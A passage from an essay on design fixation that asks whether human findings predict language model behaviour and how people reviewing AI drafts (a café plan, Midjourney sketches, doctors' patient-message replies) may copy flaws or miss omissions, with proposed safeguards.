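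Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also found in *IDEAFix* that instructions help. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, 81 design briefs, such as one for an irrigation system. Short prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas beyond the usual categories produced more novel ideas than plain requests, and generally did better than prompts based on elaborate creativity methods. Ideas from different models still resembled one another.

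These instructions were to search more widely, whereas a ban on copying refers to something already in the prompt. A ban on straws also adds the word "straw" to the prompt, which might make straws more likely in the output. *The Illusion of Replacement* describes an older experiment by Webson and Pavlick in which models learned a task well from prompts that described it misleadingly. A model may therefore sometimes follow its examples despite the surrounding text.

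The quiz-show study offers only indirect evidence for the prediction that one example narrows output more than a varied set, because it measured correct answers, not variety. GPT-3.5's results fit the prediction loosely, and GPT-4's don't. An effect unrelated to memory is also plausible, because a single example can't show which of its features belong to the task. If three example cups differ in everything except being cups, the prompt indicates that a straw is optional.

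Uncommon examples make people's ideas more novel. When Carichon and colleagues added surprising adjectives to their briefs, the language models' ideas became more novel but less varied, the same combination that Sio and colleagues found in people. But an adjective isn't an example solution, and Carichon's team measured novelty as distance from the models' ideas for the plain brief. A model that works an odd word into every idea will score well on novelty and badly on variety without searching more widely.

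The last prediction is that a break helps. A pause has no effect on a model, because the text it works from is the same afterwards. A new conversation without the example removes the example's influence completely, which no break can do for a person. A new conversation may help even when the original prompt contained no example. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's first ideas shape its later ones, since each new word depends on the text so far. If the first few ideas combine a sensor with feedback, many of the rest may do the same. But the training data still influences the model in a new conversation, so it may well begin with the same common ideas again.

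| Prediction from people | Nearest evidence on models | Models and date of study | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| They copy incidental features | Some support in *ChatGPT as an inventor* and *Gödel Test* | ChatGPT, 2024; GPT-5, 2025 | Simpler: patterns continue, and position in the prompt matters |
| They copy flaws | No direct test; one example cut correct solutions in the quiz-show study | GPT-4, 2023 | Undecided |
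| "Do not copy" helps little | Probably false; instructions to search more widely worked | Models in Deng and colleagues' work, 2026; five models in *IDEAFix*, 2026 | Neither: training to follow instructions sets models apart |
| One example narrows output more than a varied set | Nobody measured variety; accuracy gave a mixed picture | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 | Simpler: several examples show which features are optional |
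| Uncommon examples raise novelty | Supported for unusual adjectives, not for examples | Five models in *IDEAFix*, 2026 | Simpler: the unusual word enters the ideas |
| A break helps | A pause can't; deleting the example must remove its influence | No experiment; follows from how models work | Simpler: the text has changed |

The human findings can therefore help researchers decide what to test in language models, but they don't reliably predict the results. When models do behave as predicted, they are usually continuing a pattern in the text, which doesn't require anything like a memory that is hard to suppress. Advice based on people would be too pessimistic where the predictions fail, as they do for the effect of instructions.

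### What researchers can do with a model

Design fixation is by definition unintended, and it's unclear what it would mean for a model to intentionally copy a straw from an example design. Researchers can measure repeated features and lost variety in a model's output, but they need a substitute for intention, and the most practical one is an instruction. If the prompt clearly rules out a straw and the model still produces more straws with the example than without it, the user at least didn't intend the copying.

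Researchers can also run the same model with and without the example, starting fresh each time and keeping the rest of the prompt identical. They can't do this with a person, because people remember what they have seen.

Repetition makes the measurements far more precise. If 30 per cent of designs contain a straw, a sample of 40 separate designs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, while a sample of 1,000 has one of about 3. But a thousand runs of one model are like a thousand attempts by one person who forgets each attempt before the next. They provide a lot of evidence, but only about that model, so a general claim needs several models from different developers.

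### One experiment for people and models

A direct comparison between people and language models needs the same brief and the same flawed example for both, with a control group for each. The 1991 coffee cup would be a poor choice because models have probably seen descriptions of the experiment in training. A less familiar brief might be to design a way to carry a wet umbrella on a bus without getting anything else wet.

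The example would be a rigid tube with a shoulder strap, a green cap and a drain hole in the base. The drain hole is a flaw because it lets the water run onto the floor, and the cap's colour is incidental. The tube is an overall approach that could crowd out others, such as absorbent sleeves or folding the umbrella inside out. People and models would both get the example as a written description and answer in writing, so that drawing didn't slow people down or give them details the models lacked.

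Researchers would randomly assign 240 people to four equal groups. One group would get only the brief, and another would get the brief and the example. The other two would get these same two sets of materials plus the sentence "Do not use a drain hole or a green cap." The ban needs its own control group because it may reduce drain holes even among people who have never seen one in an example. Each person would write five ideas. Several models would get the same four prompts, with 1,000 fresh runs per prompt and five ideas per run.

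Raters would score the ideas in a common format, without knowing where they came from. They would look for each feature of the example and count the kinds of solution in each set of five. The table shows one possible outcome, with invented numbers.

| Share of ideas with a drain hole | People | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 6% | 2% |
| Brief and example | 26% | 32% |
| **Repetition above baseline** | **20 points** | **30 points** |
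| Brief and ban | 4% | 1% |
| Brief, example and ban | 18% | 3% |
| **Repetition above baseline, with the ban** | **14 points** | **2 points** |

In this outcome, the human findings would be right that the model copies the flaw but wrong that it keeps doing so under a ban. If the difference stayed at 25 points under the ban, the analogy with people would look much stronger. If the model copied the green cap as often as the drain hole, it would probably be continuing the text regardless of what each part does. As with people, the copying would count as fixation only if variety also fell.

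A second stage would remove the example. People would take a fifteen-minute break and then write five more ideas without the description. The models would continue from a prompt that contained their own first five ideas but not the example. If drain holes still appeared more often than in the control runs, the model's own earlier ideas would be causing the flaw to recur. Researchers wouldn't need to run a version that also deleted those ideas, because it would be identical to the control condition.

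## What happens when people review AI drafts

Suppose a café owner wants shorter queues at lunchtime and asks an AI system for a plan. It drafts one for a £6,000 app that lets customers order ahead. The draft has the wrong closing time and a misspelled street name. Half of her customers are tourists, who probably won't install an app to buy one sandwich. A second till or a shorter menu might work better, but neither is in the draft.

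The owner is a delegator, and she has seen one solution before thinking of any herself. If the draft affects her as example solutions affect designers, she will probably repair the plan instead of replacing it. Students in the bicycle experiments changed the frame and the wheels but still drew a bicycle. She may likewise reword and shorten the plan for the app and revise its cost estimate without asking whether she needs an app.

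Flaws in the approach are also likely to remain more often than surface errors. She can correct the street name and keep the rest of the plan, but accounting for the tourists may mean giving up the app. The missing second till is even harder to notice, because nothing on the page is wrong. She is also unlikely to sense how much the draft has influenced her, since after twenty corrections the plan may feel like her own.

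These predictions go beyond the fixation experiments. People in those experiments had to produce something, but a delegator can just approve a draft. Because approval takes so little effort, the draft might influence her more than a sketch of a cup influences a designer. But someone whose task is to find faults may be more critical than someone looking for ideas.

### Anchoring and automation bias

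Two other effects could leave the owner with the same bad plan. Anchoring happens when the first value a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. If she would have guessed that an app costs £15,000, seeing £6,000 first might lower her estimate to £9,000. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, as she would if she sent the plan to her accountant unread. Fixation affects which solutions she thinks of, so it can happen even if she distrusts the plan and reads every line.

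An experimenter could separate these effects by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If fixation is at work | If anchoring is at work | If automation bias is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft has a cost of £12,000 | She considers the same range of plans | Her own estimate rises | She passes on the new figure |
| The label names a trainee as the author, not an AI system | Little changes | Little changes | She checks more |
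| She earns money for each error she finds | She corrects more details but keeps the app | Her estimate is still too close to the draft's | Much of the effect disappears |
| She has to discard the draft and write her own plan | The app reappears | Her estimate stays close to £6,000 | There is no output left to accept |

The last change is the most informative. If people who have discarded the draft still propose an app more often than a control group that never saw it, automation bias can't be the reason. Neither can anchoring in the strict sense, because an app isn't a numerical value, although researchers sometimes describe people fixated on an idea as "anchored" on it.

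### Sketching with an image generator

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues adapted the 1991 method to AI. They recruited 60 people at a university who had some experience of visual design, though few had worked in the industry. Each had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot's avatar, the character that represents it on screen. The brief described the chatbot as kind, loving, caring and intelligent.

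Everyone saw an example avatar, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers tracked. Twenty people then worked without further help, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney. Because all three groups saw the robot, the experiment measures how much a tool adds to fixation but not how much the robot caused.

The table converts the study's statistical estimates into everyday units. Originality is the share of other participants who did not come up with the same kind of idea. Instead of p-values, the researchers used Bayesian statistics, which give the probability that an effect is harmful.

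| Measure | No tool | Image search | Midjourney | Probability that Midjourney made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example features in a typical sketch (out of 14) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | Nearly 100% |
| Number of sketches | Comparison level | 39% fewer | 19% fewer | 76% |
| Kinds of sketch after the first | Comparison level | 32% fewer | 25% fewer | 86% |
| Originality | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 97% |

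The result for fixation is the firmest. In a typical sketch, people with Midjourney repeated about one and a half more of the robot's features than people without a tool. People with image search repeated almost as many as the Midjourney group. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues conclude that Midjourney caused more fixation than image search, but the gap is only about a third of a feature, much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. Looking at finished pictures may have this effect whether or not AI made them.

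The estimates suggest that AI users had fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but the evidence is weaker than the usual summary implies. The true effect on the number of sketches could plausibly be anything from a halving to a 30 per cent increase. The estimated drop disappeared once the researchers allowed for the time people spent sketching, so prompting and waiting for pictures probably caused it. The effect on variety could also be zero. The drop in originality is more certain, but the researchers call it negligible.

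The participants' prompts help explain the copying. They wrote 117 prompts, averaging just 3.5 words. Two-thirds used words from the brief or words about robots, such as "kind loving caring robot". Sketches tended to have more of the example's features when the Midjourney pictures just before them did too (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't show that the pictures caused the copying, because someone who already has a robot in mind will both ask for one and draw one.

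Other participants copied Midjourney's images instead of the robot. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces, all close to the pictures on the screen. The researchers call this fixation displacement. These sketches score low for fixation because the score counts only features of the robot.

Displacement is the more important problem for a delegator because the AI draft is usually the only example she sees. A study that measured copying only from an earlier example could count her as free of fixation even if she copied the draft. To measure her fixation properly, researchers would have to calculate how much more often than baseline she repeats the draft's own features.

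Participants in the experiment used the pictures as inspiration for their own sketches and didn't have to approve or correct a draft, so it isn't a study of review. They used a version of Midjourney from May 2023, and the researchers describe the results as a picture of "somewhat naïve use".

### Studies that found gains or no difference

Two experiments in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* found large benefits from AI at one stage of design. In the first, 192 students, 84 of them design majors, made a poster to promote a rural county in China. They worked on ideas, then turned one into a finished poster. The researchers randomly gave them an image generator for the first stage, the second, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work from 1 to 7.

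Students who had AI at the ideas stage scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher for novelty at the end of that stage, and design majors gained about as much as the others. At the finishing stage, AI improved the work of students from other subjects. Design majors who used it only at this stage took 57 per cent longer than design majors without it, and their work was not significantly better. However, the benefit differed significantly between the two groups only for the complexity of the posters, not for novelty or relevance, so the evidence that only students from other subjects gain at this stage is weaker than it first appears.

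In the second experiment, 120 working designers made an advert for a farm product, some of them with a newer version of Midjourney. Those who used AI at the ideas stage produced work that scored about 2.7 points higher for novelty. They improved it less than other designers did during the finishing stage but still ended about 1.6 points ahead of those who never used AI. Designers who used AI only for finishing took about 15 minutes longer and showed no significant gain.

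The researchers conclude that AI reduced fixation at the ideas stage, but their ratings can't establish this. After about ten minutes, a student with an image generator could have a detailed picture while a student without one had a rough sketch, and raters may prefer the picture because it looks more finished. Professionals with AI did try more ideas (3.7 on average, against 1.9), but some of those ideas may have come from the AI. Most professionals kept only one idea, with or without AI.

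The researchers attribute the slower finishing to experts' attachment to their own working methods. They point out that professionals with AI made 16.3 revisions on average, compared with 13.0 without it. The extra revisions could also mean that these designers were carefully checking a poor draft. The count covers elements that designers added or edited, so it fits the prediction that people repair drafts, but it doesn't show how many designers abandoned the draft's approach.

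In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found gains in novelty. They asked 36 people to design social media adverts for a research group, once with AI and once without, in varying order. Five people from the research group (the clients) and 155 online volunteers rated the adverts without knowing how they were made. Both sets of raters found the AI-supported adverts more creative and unconventional, but not more useful. The clients didn't think these adverts matched their group's identity any better, and criticised some as "too busy".

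Fu and colleagues found that a single session with AI made no significant difference to participants' own creative ability, which they tested afterwards with tasks such as finding unusual uses for an object. After using AI, people new to the tools did better on these tasks than people already familiar with the tools, but this comparison splits a small sample and needs repeating.

In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (Krajcer, Schut and colleagues, 2026), 35 students on a user experience design course developed 214 concepts, with and without ChatGPT. Experts rated the two sets about equally creative. The study could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

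The students felt less confident, less stimulated and less absorbed when they used ChatGPT, and they thought their concepts were less useful. Thirty of the 35 asked it for a detailed concept, often by pasting in their design question or the whole brief. Krajcer and colleagues identified eight who used its ideas with minimal changes. One of the eight realised only during the interview that he or she had "just" taken an idea.

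That remark supports the prediction that delegators don't sense the influence, but other people knew they were copying. A participant in the Midjourney experiment described his method as "copy it and then tweak it a little bit". Eleven of the students also complained that ChatGPT kept returning to similar concepts. People can evidently notice that they have copied a draft, or that the drafts are alike, but they have no comparable way to notice an idea that neither they nor the AI system produced.

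Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. In the Midjourney experiment, researchers counted copied features and kinds of idea across everything a person sketched. In the poster and advert experiments, raters judged one or two pieces of work. A designer can consider fewer alternatives and still hand in a poster that looks more original, so both results could be true of the same person. Improvements in the software are a less likely explanation, because the students who made posters used an early image generator and still benefited.

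The stage of the task matters too. AI raised ratings most when designers were looking for ideas, and it slowed experts down when they were finishing their own. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports that AI was most useful at a later stage in Chen and Chan's advertising experiment. Adverts got more clicks when people wrote them and a language model polished them than when the model wrote them, especially if the people weren't experts. Trained graphic designers may find it hard to fit a generated picture into their work, while inexperienced writers have fewer habits for a model's edits to disrupt.

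Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide some of the closest evidence on what people do with a draft, though their study had no comparison group. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, they asked 14 people to redesign the health apps on their phones with Figma Make, a tool that turns a description into a working interface. Participants often kept or adapted features they hadn't asked the tool to add. Their charts varied widely, but their designs for talking to an AI system mostly looked like ordinary chat windows.

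Keeping an unrequested feature can be sensible, because participants sometimes recognised a useful idea in one. But Bhat and colleagues point out that it becomes hard to tell which parts of a finished design reflect what a person wanted. Someone who delegated the drafting of her plan has the same difficulty if she later has to explain why it includes something.

### How well reviewers catch errors

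Researchers can measure how well people review a draft by planting errors in it and calculating the detection rate, which is the share of planted errors that people correct. They also need to compare the result with the work of people who write without a draft, because those people make mistakes too.

Suppose 40 per cent of doctors who review a draft reply leave in a wrong dose, and 10 per cent of doctors who write their own reply give the same wrong dose. The draft then accounts for 30 percentage points of the reviewers' error rate. Suppose the draft also lacks a question about other medicines, which 70 per cent of reviewers fail to add and 50 per cent of doctors writing alone leave out. The draft accounts for only 20 points of that rate. In this invented case, reviewers miss the omission more often than the wrong dose, but the draft adds less to the rate of omissions than to the rate of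 wrong doses.

Review can remove a large share of serious errors. *For the record*, a review of research on voice software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. These figures compare notes before and after review, so they can't show whether doctors would have made fewer errors by writing the notes themselves.

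Speech recognition is also a favourable case for the reviewer. Many of its errors are wrong words, which someone who knows what the doctor meant can recognise. The software doesn't usually choose an approach for the doctor to question. *For the record* adds that omissions may be especially difficult to identify, because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. This supports one of the predictions for delegators, but it doesn't show that fixation is the cause, since a reviewer could also overlook a missing item because they didn't know about it.

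Language models now draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 that examined these drafts. In trials in working clinics, few doctors used the drafts, and nearly all of the drafts needed editing. The drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies. Many doctors felt the drafts lightened their work, but measurements of the time saved were inconsistent.

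Low use counts against strong automation bias in these early trials, since doctors who ignore most drafts aren't accepting them blindly. The editing is harder to interpret. Doctors fixated on a draft would repair it instead of replacing it, but so would careful doctors whose draft was mostly sound. Many of the studies measured edit distance, the amount of text someone has to change to turn the draft into the final message. Cutting three polite sentences scores far higher than adding a vital "not", so edit distance is a poor guide to which kinds of error survive.

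A larger analysis by Dartmouth College researchers gives a better idea of what reviewers have to look for. It covered 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, and measured how closely AI replies matched what doctors would write. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the drafts often ran too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and skipped follow-up questions. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that they also often missed the clinical context.

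The skipped questions are the most relevant to fixation. If a patient writes that she feels dizzy, a doctor may need to ask about new medicines before giving any advice. A draft that goes straight to advice takes the wrong approach, even if every sentence in it is true. A doctor who focuses on correcting those sentences may send accurate advice for the wrong problem. The Dartmouth comparison shows how drafts differ from doctors' replies, but not how often doctors notice the differences.

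Good writing may make such flaws harder to see. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by real doctors. They found the GPT replies significantly more readable and empathetic, but not significantly different in accuracy or relevance. Readers who judge accuracy by polish would overrate the GPT replies. With only ten replies of each kind, though, the experiment could have missed a difference in accuracy.

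Bitterman, a researcher quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, warns that doctors who rely more on language models could miss errors that harm patients. She calls human review essential but not sufficient. Her concern about automation bias is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement of how often doctors catch such errors.

For code, the experiment by Perry and colleagues did include a group working without AI. But the researchers assessed the finished programs, so the comparison doesn't show what share of faulty suggestions people caught. The assistant users' misplaced confidence in their code is at least as consistent with automation bias as with fixation. To test for fixation, researchers would have to take the suggestions away and see whether people kept using the same insecure method.

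### Safeguards for delegators

People who ask an AI for a draft can guard against fixation before they ask, in how they word the request, and when they check the result. Most of the advice on how to do this comes from experiments on other tasks.

| Safeguard | Nearest evidence | Status for AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Write or sketch her own version first | Adverts did better when AI polished people's own writing | Tested for clicks, not for fixation |
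| Write criteria first | Warnings work better when they name specific features | Inferred |
| Ask for several different drafts | People made better adverts when they developed prototypes side by side | Inferred |
| Ask for a rough draft | Rough or partial examples caused less fixation | Inferred |
| Mark what the AI system added | Researchers recommend it for design studies | Inferred |
| Check the draft against the brief | Reviewers find omissions hard to see | Inferred |

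The café owner could spend five minutes writing down her own ideas, such as "second till" and "shorter menu", before she opens the AI tool. She could then compare the draft with her list and see which ideas she had before the draft could influence her. The advertising experiment supports writing ideas down first, but clicks measure how well an advert attracts readers, not how many alternatives its writer considered. She could also fixate on her own first idea, so a list of several short ideas is probably safer than one finished plan.

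Criteria make some flaws in an approach as easy to check as a spelling mistake. If she writes "must work for someone who visits once", she can see that the app fails without having to think of the tourists while she reads about its features. She should write the criteria before she sees the draft, because afterwards she might choose ones that an app happens to meet, such as "must reduce the time each order takes at the counter".

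The case for several drafts rests on work by Dow and colleagues, as described by Fu and colleagues. Some people designed an advert by making five prototypes one at a time, with feedback after each. Others made three before getting any feedback, then two more. The second group's adverts performed better, including in real click-through data. But these people made their own prototypes. Someone who delegates the task and receives three drafts hasn't done that work, and may simply pick the best-looking one.

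Three drafts also help only if they take different approaches. Three plans for an app, each with a different colour scheme and price, could strengthen her belief that an app is the obvious answer. She can instead ask for one plan that needs no technology, one that costs nothing and one that changes what the café sells. The concept cards in HAICo, the poster tool, work similarly.

There is weaker evidence that FocusGen, another tool that offers varied directions, works as a safeguard. Choi and colleagues had 16 creative professionals do a task with their usual AI tool and then the same task with FocusGen. Everyone worked in that order, so any improvement could have come from practice. The researchers acknowledge this and leave a controlled comparison to later work.

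Rough drafts may leave the delegator freer to change direction. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest asking image generators for abstract or partial pictures, and cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2014) in which such pictures reduced fixation. *Inkspire* (2025) cites earlier research in which detailed images caused more fixation than rough sketches, but notes that experiments on AI and fixation have produced contradictory results. For a written plan, the equivalent would be one sentence for each option. The delegator can easily reject a sentence, and has no polished paragraphs to start repairing.

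Marking what the AI system added is a smaller step. Bhat and colleagues advise researchers to distinguish the features that participants asked for from those the tool introduced. The owner could highlight everything in the draft that she didn't request, then decide whether she would have paid for each item if it hadn't already been there.

Finally, she can check the draft against the brief, one requirement at a time. This should help her notice omissions, because she has a list of what to look for. It works only if the brief describes the problem without including a solution. If she asked for "a plan for an ordering app", the draft will pass even though it leaves out the second till. She should instead check it against her original goal, a shorter queue at lunchtime.
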